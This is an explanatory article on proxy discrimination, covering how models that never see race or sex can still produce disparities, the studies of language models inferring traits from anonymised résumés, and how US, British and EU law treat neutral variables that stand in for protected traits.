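# Proxy discrimination and behavioural clusters: can a model that never sees protected attributes be audited for disparate impact and held liable for it?

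## How can a model that never sees race or sex treat people differently by it?

Proxy discrimination is the use of a neutral-seeming variable, alone or combined with others, in place of a trait that the law forbids a decision-maker to act on. The variable is called a proxy, and the trait is called a protected attribute. Race, sex, age and disability are familiar examples of protected attributes, though the list differs by statute. Proxy discrimination matters more now that lenders, employers, insurers and hospitals base many decisions on statistical models, and commonly withhold protected attributes from those models as a precaution. A blind model, which receives no protected attribute as an input, can still approve men far more often than women, or white applicants far more often than Black ones. The firm that runs it may not know, since it often has no record of anyone's race or sex to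 check the results against.

Some researchers try to reduce such gaps without collecting those records. Their algorithms group people who behave alike in the data into "behavioural clusters", and developers then give the small clusters extra weight when they build the model. Whether the law can apply to a model that never sees race or sex, and whether this reweighting helps, both depend on how the difference between groups gets into the model.

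### Redlining

The standard example is redlining, which predates computer models. Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* (2023) defines it as denying people credit because of where they live, even when they personally qualify for the loan. Its federal history begins in the 1930s, when the US government entered the mortgage market through two agencies. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), founded in 1933, bought existing mortgages to relieve the banks, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934, insured new mortgages against default. HOLC produced maps of major cities that graded each neighbourhood by credit risk and marked the lowest grade in red. Black households lived disproportionately in the red areas.

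Economic historians now put more of the blame on the FHA than the popular account does, which holds that the HOLC maps caused the harm. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, found that from the start the FHA did not insure mortgages in the poor city neighbourhoods where most urban Black Americans lived. That pattern came before the HOLC maps and barely changed after them, while HOLC itself lent widely in the same neighbourhoods and to Black homeowners. The FHA's choices influenced private lenders because new federal rules encouraged banks to hold the loans it insured. The Metropole's *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story* (2023), an essay on an urban-history blog, assigns the maps a larger role, because a federal board ran mapping workshops with several hundred institutions and offered the HOLC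 maps as the model to copy. Neither agency created the segregation. Research summarised in NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021) found that the maps locked in a pattern that already existed.

Under redlining, a loan officer who never asked an applicant's race and went only by neighbourhood would turn away most of a city's Black applicants. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) describes how many financial institutions did this deliberately once statutes barred them from considering race, refusing to serve mostly Black areas and giving other reasons in public. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed racially motivated redlining but did not undo residential segregation, so a US ZIP code still carries information about race. A lending model that gives weight to ZIP code could disadvantage applicants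 of colour across the board, as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warns in *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, even if nobody at the lender intended it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes between a bank that marks down a neighbourhood in order to avoid Black customers and a bank whose model happens to mark it down. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. An employer who refuses to hire women commits it, and so does the first bank, even though it uses addresses as cover. Disparate impact means unjustified, disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral practice, regardless of intent. European and British law draw roughly the same line between direct and indirect discrimination.

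*What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) illustrates disparate impact with a stockroom whose owner hires only people at least six feet tall. The rule does not mention sex, but it excludes far more women than men. The owner then has to show a real need for it, perhaps that workers must reach the top shelves. Even if the owner does so, the applicants can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, such as step stools, that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. The idea entered US law in 1971 with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against a power company whose job criteria disproportionately screened out Black applicants and had no significant relation to how well people did the work.

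A blind model usually raises a claim of disparate impact rather than intentional discrimination. Prince and Schwarcz report that most commentators and courts think software cannot discriminate intentionally apart from the people who program or use it. If those people did not want the disparity, and perhaps did not know of it, there is little intent to find. Several federal statutes do not recognise disparate impact, so people harmed by a blind model may have no claim under them.

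### What remains after the column is gone

Training a model takes examples, inputs and a target. A lender might have the files of ten thousand past borrowers, which are the examples. Each file holds facts known at the time of the application, such as income, district and years in the current job, which are the inputs. It also records whether the borrower repaid, which is the target the model is trained to predict. A training program starts with a poor guess at how the inputs relate to the target, compares its predictions with what happened, adjusts the weight on each input, and repeats until the predictions stop improving. The lender then enters the same kinds of facts about new applicants to predict whether they will repay.

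The program keeps any input that helps predict repayment and doesn't need a theory of why it does. It doesn't need the law's categories either. Swisher (2026) observes in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* that a hiring tool sorts applicants into higher and lower scorers, using features such as schooling, commuting distance, word choice and gaps in employment, and almost never sorts them into Black and white.

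A lender might delete the column for race before training, an approach researchers call "fairness through unawareness". According to *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025), research has shown that this is generally insufficient, because other variables can encode group membership. The following example shows this by counting people in a city with two groups of 500, A and B, and two districts.

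| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in district 1 | 400 | 100 |
| Lives in district 2 | 100 | 400 |
| Approved by a model that accepts district 1 only | 80% | 20% |

The model has one input, the district, and one rule. The lender can truthfully say that it treats any two people from the same district identically, whatever their group. But the model approves group A at four times the rate of group B. The adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the best-treated group, is therefore 0.25, and US employment regulators generally start to worry below 0.8. District also predicts group fairly well. Someone who knew only an applicant's district could guess their group correctly 80% of the time, against 50% with no information.

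Deleting the district too works only if no other column helps to reveal the applicant's group, which is rarely true of modern data sets. Many weak clues together can be as informative as one strong clue. Suppose a data set holds ten neutral facts about an applicant, each 1.5 times as likely to be true of members of one group as of the other. Starting from an even guess, one such fact raises the probability that the applicant belongs to the favoured group to only 60%. But if the facts are independent of one another within each group, the odds multiply. Two facts that point to the same group give odds of 2.25 to 1, five give about 7.6 to 1, and ten give about 58 to 1, which is a probability of about 98%.

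If each fact points the right way 60% of the time, all ten will do so for fewer than one person in a hundred. A more typical person has six facts pointing one way and four the other, which leaves odds of 2.25 to 1. A guesser who goes with the majority of the ten facts will be right for about 73% of people, and with a hundred such facts, for about 98%. Real facts overlap, so the odds grow more slowly than the multiplication suggests. For example, a subscription to a football magazine adds little once the model has the football club membership. But firms now buy or collect transactions, search queries, browsing records and location data, so a hundred facts is a small amount to hold on one person.

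### Language models and anonymous résumés

Researchers have recently measured this build-up of clues in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which some employers use to screen job applications. These models can connect a hobby with a sex or a language with an ethnic group without training on the employer's own files, because the text they learned from is full of such connections. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 neutral résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore and turned them into 4,000 variants. The variants carried no names and differed only in an extra section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two sexes.

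The researchers then asked models to identify the candidate's ethnicity and gender, and scored the answers by F1, a measure that reaches 1 when every answer is right. Across the models tested, the scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. For one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers also added the clues one type at a time. One type of clue was nearly enough to identify ethnicity, as with the district in the two-district city. Languages alone raised the score from 0.130 to about 0.97, and the other clues added little. Identifying gender took several types of clue together, as with the ten weak facts. The score was 0.474 with languages only, and rose to 0.774 when activities were added, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies.

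Tan and colleagues deliberately used obvious clues in that experiment, drawn from common stereotypes, to test whether models would react. Human volunteers who saw all the clues did about as well as the models. Real résumés probably contain subtler clues. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested clues that became subtler in stages. All 620 of its Australian résumés listed English as the only language, and only a few sentences about community life and interests hinted at one of five backgrounds. Nine models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time overall, and 100% of the time when the clues were explicit. With the subtlest clues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% for the worst model to 69.0% for the best, so how much a résumé reveals depends heavily on the model.

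A language model can even introduce clues to a person's sex when it writes about them. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several models write German résumés from the profiles of 30 real job-seekers, pairing each profile with 40 different names so that the qualifications were the same for men and women. They then removed the names, converted gendered job titles to neutral forms, and trained a simple word-counting classifier on the résumés. The classifier could still reliably distinguish résumés written for male names from those written for female names, using slight differences in the choice between formally neutral words. It could only weakly distinguish those written for Turkish names from those written for German names.

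A model that can infer a protected attribute may not act on it. Proxy capacity is how well the attribute can be recovered from a variable, and proxy use is whether the model's decisions depend on that information. Chen and Xiao looked for both. When they had the models score the same résumés for suitability, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale, and most models shortlisted everybody. By contrast, Tan and colleagues found an average gap of six or seven percentage points between the best- and worst-treated groups, with Chinese and Caucasian men generally treated best.

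Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and Xiao showed that forcing a model to choose between two equal candidates can create the appearance of severe bias. Their forced-choice test gave a ratio of 0.39, but the apparent bias disappeared when they allowed ties. Tan and colleagues did allow ties, so this flaw cannot explain all of their result. So far, there is strong evidence that language models can infer race or sex from anonymous text, but mixed evidence that they then treat people differently because of it. Showing that a model uses this information, and not just that it can infer it, requires separate statistical tests.

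### Three situations that share one word

In the two-district city, the model presumably preferred district 1 because past borrowers there had the better record. They could have had that record for quite different reasons, and people use the word "proxy" whatever the reason.

The same approval rates, 80% and 20%, could arise under any of three explanations. Members of group A may repay more often wherever they live, for example because the city's employers pay them more. The district then predicts repayment only because it indicates the group, and two members of group A from different districts have the same prospects of repaying. Alternatively, the main factory in district 2 may have closed, causing residents from both groups to fall behind on their loans. The district then predicts repayment even among members of the same group, although it also correlates with group. Finally, the files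 may record which borrowers the lender sent to debt collectors, not who repaid, and staff may have been quicker to send borrowers from district 2. The target then measures the wrong thing, and no comparison within the files can reveal the error.

Prince and Schwarcz reserve the term proxy discrimination for cases in which the variable reveals the group. Under their definition, a neutral practice must disproportionately harm a protected group and be useful to the firm at least partly because it does. Their main example is a life insurer that charges more to members of a Facebook group campaigning for better access for African Americans to tests for BRCA variants, inherited gene variants that greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the model also included each applicant's genetic risk,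 membership would probably stop predicting anything, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic information. If the model included race instead, membership would predict claims just as well as before, because its predictive power never came from race. Black customers pay more because membership correlates with race, and that may amount to disparate impact, but under this definition it is not proxy discrimination by race.

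In practice, it is hard to tell whether a variable is a proxy, as credit records in car and home insurance show. They predict claims, and they are worse on average among poor and minority customers. Critics say that they stand in for income and race. Prince and Schwarcz find this plausible on its face but not well supported, since much of the evidence suggests that credit records reflect how careful a person is. A model can also produce a disparity without a proxy in this narrow sense. The Leadership Conference recounts that an independent monitor found no proxies for race in the lending model of Upstart, a US company, but still found that it approved Black applicants at lower rates.

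### Why prediction leads to proxies

Prince and Schwarcz's central claim is that a model that never sees a protected attribute will "inevitably" discriminate by proxy if the attribute helps to predict the target in a way that no permitted variable in the data captures more directly. Training puts weight on any input that improves the prediction. If the missing attribute would improve it, whatever correlates with that attribute will improve it too, so training will put weight on the correlate. If the most obvious stand-in is removed, the weight moves to the next best, which people will find harder to recognise. More data makes the substitute better. The discrimination is a by-product of predicting well and requires no intent to get round the law.

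They describe two ways to meet the condition. In the first, the attribute causes the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease is about the purest example, because people with enough repeats in it almost always develop the disease and nothing else independently predicts it. Without the test result, an insurer's model would use family history or visits to a support group's website instead. In the second, the attribute is correlated with a cause that is hard to measure. Sex predicts insurance claims because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and insurers can't easily observe care. If sex is removed, the model may use purchases at a men's clothing shop instead, an example Prince (2020) gave US insurance legislators in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*.

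Proxy discrimination can occur but is avoidable when the real cause is measurable but missing from the data. Suppose an employer wants tall workers, but its files omit height. The model infers sex from Netflix viewing habits because sex correlates with height. If the data included height, inferring sex would serve no purpose. Better data can also solve the car insurer's problem over time, as devices in cars begin to record sudden stops, but it cannot solve the insurer's problem in the Huntington's case.

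The argument seems sound, but proxy discrimination is inevitable only if the condition holds. Prince and Schwarcz say that proxy discrimination cannot arise if a protected attribute has no link to the target, though disparate impact still may. The data must also contain something that correlates with the attribute, and a model with five carefully chosen inputs may contain very little that does. The link to the target plainly exists in much of health insurance, where the law forbids the use of medical history because it predicts costs. It is much harder to tell whether it exists for race in lending or hiring, since the causes are usually mixed. Prince and Schwarcz give the example of sex and length of life, where hormones, smoking, dangerous jobs and social roles all play some part, so one model can show all these patterns at once. They concede that identifying in advance which models will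 discriminate by proxy is immensely difficult, perhaps impossible.

### When the target is wrong

Their argument takes the target for granted, and the best-known case of racial bias in a blind model came from the target. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry applied tools of this type to roughly 200 million people a year. The team obtained the scores, inputs and later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital for 2013 to 2015. The inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but specifically excluded race.

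Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Around the 97th percentile, where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fair cut-off by replacing healthier white patients just above the line with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick near the line. In the simulation, the Black share of enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

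The problem arose because the developers wanted to predict who would need care but trained the model to predict who would cost money. Need and cost usually go together, but the health system spent $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, which the authors attribute to barriers to access, distrust and the conduct of doctors. The model showed little racial bias as a forecast of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so a reviewer who compared its predictions with actual costs would have passed it. Searching for inputs that act as proxies for race would not have revealed the root of the problem either, because a model that predicts cost accurately will understate the needs of people on whom the system spends too little, whatever inputs it uses.

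Obermeyer and colleagues suspect the same fault in other fields. Police models predict recorded crime, which partly reflects where officers look, and hiring models predict past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings. They found the fault fairly easy to repair in the health model. When they trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the target was total cost and 26.7% if it was chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own records of 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version whose target combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. That version still did not receive race as an input.

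## When does the law treat a neutral variable as a stand-in for a protected class?

The lending model in the two-district city judged applicants only by their district, which usually revealed their group. If a court would treat a rejection by district as a rejection by group, the applicant can claim disparate treatment. US lenders can rarely justify such treatment, and under European law lenders usually cannot even try. Otherwise, the applicant has to claim disparate impact. The lender can answer that claim with a good enough business reason, and the claim is not available under the US Constitution.

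Courts look mainly at the decision-maker's intent and at how closely the variable correlates with the protected trait. They disagree about how much weight to give each, and the US Supreme Court has been inconsistent.

### Purpose and foresight in US constitutional law

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a test for police recruits in Washington, D.C., that white applicants passed at a higher rate than Black applicants. Nobody had shown that racial discrimination influenced the test's design. To prove that a neutral law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, a challenger must trace its unequal harm to a discriminatory purpose, because harming one race more than another is not enough by itself.

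The Court explained what it meant by purpose in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every military veteran who passed a civil service examination above almost everyone else who passed. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, got the second-highest score on one examination in 1971 but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men, mainly because the military draft had never applied to women. The legislators must have known this. A lower-court judge thought the harm to women was inevitable.

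The Supreme Court agreed that the harm was foreseeable but still ruled for the state. It first considered whether "veteran" was a stand-in for sex. It was willing to infer this from the law's impact alone if nothing neutral could plausibly explain the law, but this law disadvantaged too many men for that inference. The Court's figures for appointments between 1963 and 1973 imply that about 38% of the non-veterans hired were men. The Court then considered whether the legislators had meant to disadvantage women. Feeney had to prove that they chose the law at least partly "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. The trial court had found that they wanted to reward veterans, and Feeney had conceded that the law was not a pretext.

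Suppose a lender knows its model rejects most applicants from group B but keeps it because it predicts repayment well. Under *Feeney*, the lender is acting in spite of the disparity, not because of it, so even a perfect audit of the model would not by itself prove a discriminatory purpose. Swisher calls the intent test essentially useless for algorithms because software has no intent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, faced this problem after employers using Workday's screening software rejected more than a hundred of his applications. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and left him to pursue disparate impact.

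### Pension status and age

*Davis* and *Feeney* apply to governments. For private firms, the leading case on the use of a correlated variable is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazen Paper Company v. Biggins* (1993). The company hired Walter Biggins at 52 and fired him at 62, apparently a few weeks before his pension would have vested at ten years' service. His replacement was 35, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). A jury found age discrimination, and the appeals court agreed, reasoning that his pension would not have been so close to vesting if he had not been 62.

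The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. Age and years of service usually rise together, but the Court called them "analytically distinct". A 38-year-old who has spent a whole career at one firm has more years of service than a 60-year-old hired last month. Congress passed the age discrimination statute to combat false beliefs about what older workers can do, and an employer that fires someone to save pension money need not hold any such belief. A reason other than age falls outside the statute even if it is illegal. Biggins had also won a claim under a separate federal law that forbids interference with pensions, but that violation did not by itself make his firing age discrimination.

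The Court said an employer could still be liable if pension status served as its proxy for age, meaning that it assumed the two go together and acted on that assumption. It sent the case back to the lower court to reconsider the other evidence. In 2008, in *Kentucky Ret. Sys. v. Equal Emp't Opportunity Comm'n*, the Court confirmed that, without evidence of intent, a dismissal based on pension status is not a dismissal because of age.

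On this view, a variable becomes a proxy because of what the employer believes about it. A trained model has no beliefs about age, but it may put weight on years of service only because they indicate age, which would be proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's sense. *Hazen Paper* does not settle how to treat such a model. A plaintiff could argue that the model's decisions in effect depended on age, and the employer could reply that nobody at the firm was thinking about age.

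### When a close fit is enough

Courts sometimes treat a neutral variable as the protected trait itself without closely examining intent. The older examples are obvious evasions. Oklahoma once exempted people from its literacy test for voters if their ancestors could vote before 1870, when the Fifteenth Amendment barred racial discrimination in voting. The exemption did not mention race, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1915 in *Guinn v. United States*.

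The Court relied on that precedent in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), which *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, examines at length. Hawaii allowed only descendants of the people who lived in the islands in 1778 to vote for the trustees of an agency that managed resources for Indigenous Hawaiians. Harold Rice, a white man born and raised in Hawaii, could not vote in these elections. The state pointed out that the rule did not follow race closely. A person with one sixty-fourth of the required ancestry could vote, while a wholly Polynesian person whose ancestors lived elsewhere in 1778 could not. The Court still ruled for Rice, holding that a class defined by ancestry does not become race-neutral because some members of the race fall outside it. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that Oklahoma had used ancestry to shut out Black voters, while Hawaii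 had used it to give some power back to a people who had once governed themselves.

*Rice* is hard to square with *Feeney*. Massachusetts escaped liability partly because its category included so many men, yet Hawaii lost even though its category was also an imperfect fit. The most likely explanation is that the justices in *Rice* thought they could see the law's purpose, which was to preserve a distinct people, and regarded that purpose as racial. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority in *Rice*, but Hawaii should have won under the reasoning he used in 2023. He argued then that laws passed after the Civil War to help "freedmen" were race-neutral because not all Black Americans had been slaves, so the category did not match race exactly.

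Lower courts have put the idea of close fit more directly. In *McWright v. Alexander*, a 1992 disability case, a federal appeals court gave grey hair as an example of a stand-in for age, although a few young people have it. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) notes that the court also mentioned wheelchairs, as a case of what it called "constructive" disparate treatment. Another appeals court built on this in *Pacific Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach* (2013). The city had restricted group living in most residential districts, and there was evidence that officials wanted to keep out homes for people recovering from addiction, whom federal law can protect as disabled. The appeals court reversed a ruling for the city. It described proxy discrimination as a form of open discrimination, which arises when a neutral criterion is so closely associated with a group that using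 it amounts to naming the group. It also held that a city can't excuse discrimination by harming some other people too. Without that holding, anyone could get around a rule about fit by adding a few outsiders to the burdened class.

Neither court set a number, and a close association is not always enough. In *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions*, a company withdrew a job offer from a Black woman who refused to cut off her locks. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, argued that the hairstyle was directly associated with race. The appeals court accepted a historical and cultural association, but held that the statute protects only traits people cannot change. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out that this rule would exclude most of what a model uses. People can change their address, shopping and browsing, however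 reliably these reveal their race.

### Redlining and the reason for choosing a neighbourhood

US courts have treated redlining as intentional discrimination when a lender avoids an area because of who lives there. In *Laufman v. Oakley Building & Loan* (1976), a federal court in Ohio held that the Fair Housing Act covers a refusal to lend because of the race of the neighbours. The couple who sued were white, so their own race could not have been the reason for the refusal.

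In a more recent case, *Williams v. Dart*, judges in Cook County, Illinois, had granted defendants release before trial. The sheriff reviewed their cases himself and refused to let some of them go after considering their charges, arrest history and neighbourhood. More than eighty people stayed in custody, four in five of them Black. An appeals court allowed a claim of intentional racial discrimination to proceed, because criteria that correlate so closely with race can support an inference of intent. It called neighbourhood a plausible proxy for race, noting that Chicago is among the most segregated cities in the country. It also accepted arrest history, given allegations about whom the Chicago police had arrested, but said that nobody had explained how the pending charge worked as a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* criticises that distinction, since there is also good evidence of racial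 disparities in charging.

The decision concerned only whether the case could go forward, but it shows that in most US cases a close fit between a neutral variable and a protected class is evidence of someone's state of mind. A court can infer much more from a sheriff's choice of three criteria, each of which he could have left out, than from a ZIP code among several hundred inputs that a training program weighted automatically. Plaintiffs are now testing this in court. A complaint filed against Sirius XM in August 2025 alleges that its hiring software screened out Black applicants using data that included schools, employment history and ZIP codes.

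### Direct discrimination in Britain and the European Union

In British and EU law, a decision-maker can discriminate directly without meaning to. The classic British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, but only he had to pay. Although the council only wanted to help pensioners, the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination, because Mr James would have swum free but for his sex.

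Massachusetts had done something similar in *Feeney*. It based its preference on veteran status, which the armed forces had largely reserved for men, but the US Supreme Court said the military's history of discrimination was not at issue. Eastleigh based its discount on a pension age that Parliament had set differently for each sex, and lost. The outcomes differed partly because of the facts, since many men were non-veterans but no woman aged 60 to 64 had to pay to swim. The courts also treated motive differently. Massachusetts won because it had a legitimate reason unrelated to sex, whereas having such a reason was no defence for Eastleigh.

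British judges have since required "exact correspondence" between the criterion and the trait, as Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*. In a claim of discrimination against men, this means that everyone who loses out must be a man, though some men may be unaffected, as men over 65 were in *James*. The last section's example of a hundred weak facts that together identify a person's group 98% of the time would therefore fail this test, because some of the people the model turned away would belong to the other group.

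The Court of Justice of the European Union applies a looser standard, asking whether a criterion is "inextricably linked" to a trait. It found such a link between pregnancy and sex in *Dekker* (1990). In *WABE* (2021) it held that an employer's ban on all visible religious and political symbols at work was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a religion or belief. But a ban limited to large, conspicuous symbols could be, because some religions require a head covering. Some people wear large symbols for political reasons, so the British test would probably have given the opposite answer on that ban. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), where a Danish lender had asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity, the court held that country of birth does not by itself reveal ethnic origin, since no country can be presumed to have only one ethnic group.

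*CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015) comes closest to redlining. An electricity company in the town of Dupnitsa usually fixed its meters less than two metres above the ground. In one district, where most residents were Roma, it put them six or seven metres up, too high to read. The company said this prevented tampering. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, complained.

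The court held that she could claim because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. It also held that the presence of other ethnic groups in the district did not rule out direct discrimination. The test was whether the company had adopted the practice because most of the residents were Roma. The court left that question to the Bulgarian judges but pointed to evidence that it had, including the company's statements that Roma people did most of the tampering. If the judges found no such reason, the practice could still be indirect discrimination, and the company would have to show that nothing less harmful would protect its network.

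*James* and *CHEZ* offer two routes to direct discrimination. A criterion that fits the protected trait tightly enough qualifies whatever the motive, and a looser fit can be enough if the trait was the actual reason for using the criterion. A model that never sees ethnicity, trained by people who never thought about it, will seldom meet either test.

### Proxy capacity and proxy use

Weerts and colleagues try to turn the case law on close fit into a test that a claimant or developer could apply to software. They leave aside cases such as *CHEZ*, which depend on a person's conscious or unconscious thinking, because judges have decided those intuitively and left no test that could be applied to a machine. For the rest, they use the distinction between proxy capacity and proxy use to propose two steps. First, the model must contain a criterion, or a combination of criteria, that is inextricably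 linked to the protected trait. Second, it must apply that criterion in a way that leaves someone worse off.

At the first step, Weerts and colleagues read the cases as requiring an inextricable link to be deterministic. This is their most original claim, as most scholars had assumed that a very strong correlation was enough. A link is deterministic if the criterion would not have applied to the claimant but for the protected trait. Mr James, for example, would have reached pension age if he had been a woman. A woman who wears a headscarf for religious reasons would not wear it but for her religion, even though other people cover their heads for other reasons. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that no court has stated this rule and that judges sometimes depart from it.

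They illustrate the first step with data on 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, including each person's relationship to the head of the household. Of the people listed as husbands, 19,715 were men and one was a woman, and of those listed as wives, 2,328 were women and three were men. The statistical association between the whole column and sex is modest, because most other categories, such as "own child", reveal much less about sex. But a model that gave wives lower scores would almost certainly satisfy the first step. The same data contain 23 people born in Laos, all recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. The match is perfect, but the sample is tiny, and *Jyske Finans* makes it doubtful that a court would accept birthplace as a stand-in for race.

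Two facts that are each weakly linked to a protected trait can also be strongly linked to it in combination. Suppose a boys' school began admitting girls in a certain year. Neither having attended the school nor being over a certain age is a good indicator of sex, but everyone who meets both conditions is male. A model can find such combinations without anyone noticing. Weerts and colleagues think courts will accept at least the simpler ones as stand-ins for a protected class, though how far courts will go is an open question.

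At the second step, the criterion must have had a significant influence on the outcome, though it need not be the main cause. Being part of the background is not enough. A women-only gym that dismisses an employee for stealing from the changing room does so because of the theft, even though she could say that she would never have been there if she were a man. With software, a tester can change the variable, rerun the model and see whether the score changes. This works well for a résumé with the word "women's" in it, but badly for a photograph, because no one can change the pixels that indicate skin colour without changing anything else.

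If a claimant proves both steps, the firm generally cannot justify the discrimination, even by showing that its predictions are accurate. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not set premiums by sex, although sex helps to predict claims.

In the two-district city, the second step is easily met because the model relies only on the district. The first is not, because a fifth of each district belongs to the other group, so the applicant can claim only indirect discrimination. A resident might still argue that she would live elsewhere but for her race, and in a city with a long history of segregation she could well be right. Weerts and colleagues would probably answer that the causal link is too weak, because they treat weakly linked proxies as indirect discrimination. But then the result depends on how strong the link is, a question of degree that the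 deterministic test was supposed to avoid. They offer the framework as the clearest basis for a claim and warn that a model that passes it may still discriminate directly in some other way.

### Rules that name proxies

Some recent rules use the word "proxy", but with different meanings. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a "characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act". This definition is purely statistical, so neither intent nor the reason for the correlation matters. The regulations do not specify how close the correlation must be. They list proxies among the selection criteria that an employer may not use to discriminate, but they preserve the usual defences. An employer can therefore use a closely correlated variable if the result is not discriminatory or if the employer has a recognised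 defence.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, bars employers from using artificial intelligence that has the effect of discriminating, and separately forbids them "to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". The wording of the second ban supports two readings. An employer could read it as banning only the choice of ZIP codes in order to sort people by race, which would add little to existing law on intentional discrimination. An applicant could read it as covering any use of ZIP codes that sorts people by race in practice, which in Chicago could be most uses. The ban also singles out ZIP codes, which developers can easily delete while keeping other data that indicates where people live.

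Federal guidance issued by Attorney General Pam Bondi in July 2025 treats neutral criteria as unlawful proxies if an institution designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected trait. The guidance follows *Feeney* in requiring intent, and it mainly targets efforts to help minorities.

Legislators can avoid the question by adding a trait to the definition of a protected class. Since 2019, California and many other states have passed laws, often called CROWN Acts, that define race to include hair texture and hairstyles such as locks. An applicant in one of those states would not have to prove that her hair stands in for her race.

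### What a definition of "proxy" is for

Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar at the University of Virginia, thinks people disagree about proxies because they are answering different questions. In a 2025 draft, she sorts existing definitions by the kind of connection they treat as important. Prince and Schwarcz's definition is statistical because it depends on why the variable predicts the target. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson gives a historical definition, under which a variable is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of past discrimination against the group. *Feeney* represents a definition based on intention.

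Hellman applies these definitions to two examples. The statistical definition covers Prince and Schwarcz's insurer, which charges more to members of a Facebook group. It does not cover a lender whose model is never given race but uses ZIP codes and rejects mostly Black and Latino applicants, because ZIP codes also track wealth and would still predict repayment if the model were given everyone's race. The historical definition covers the lender but probably not the insurer, since people with a genetic condition would form support groups even in a society that had always treated them well. The definition based on intention covers neither, and almost nothing in machine learning would count as a proxy under it.

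She concludes that all of these are reasonable descriptions of how people use the word, and that no fact about proxies could show one of them to be right. Courts need to know when to treat a decision based on the variable as if it were based on the trait, and she argues that they must first decide what discrimination is. Suppose a manager sincerely thinks race is irrelevant but unconsciously marks down a Black candidate. If discrimination means acting for a reason one accepts, he has not discriminated by race, and neither does any blind model unless someone programmed it to. If it is enough that race caused the decision, he has discriminated, and a model can too. Courts must also decide why the law protects some traits and not others.

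Hellman argues that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently by them tends to demean. In her view, a variable is a proxy for such a trait if the trait helps cause the decision through that variable and if using the variable sends a similar message. A hiring model that marked down graduates of Wellesley and Smith used a proxy for sex, because these are widely known to be women's colleges. ZIP code is a closer case, but she thinks it plausibly counts as a proxy for race in lending, because the public associates lending by area with redlining.

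Hellman's account explains some judgments better than the tests the judges used. It explains why wheelchairs and grey hair seem obvious proxies, and why nobody minds about variables with no social meaning. But it looks ill-suited to the hardest cases in machine learning. A weighted combination of two hundred purchases and location records has no public meaning, so it is hard to see how using it could demean anybody, even if it identified race almost perfectly. A model might therefore escape objection on Hellman's account simply because its proxy is too obscure for people to recognise.

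*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* agrees with Hellman that no formal property makes a variable a proxy and that the choice is a moral one, but it is much more suspicious of the people who make that choice. It finds that judges in *Rice*, *Dart* and the case about locks presented contestable choices as obvious facts, guided by what it calls racial common sense. Developers now do the same under less scrutiny. A developer who deletes ZIP codes but keeps other inputs that correlate just as strongly with race has decided which inequalities matter, usually without giving a reason.

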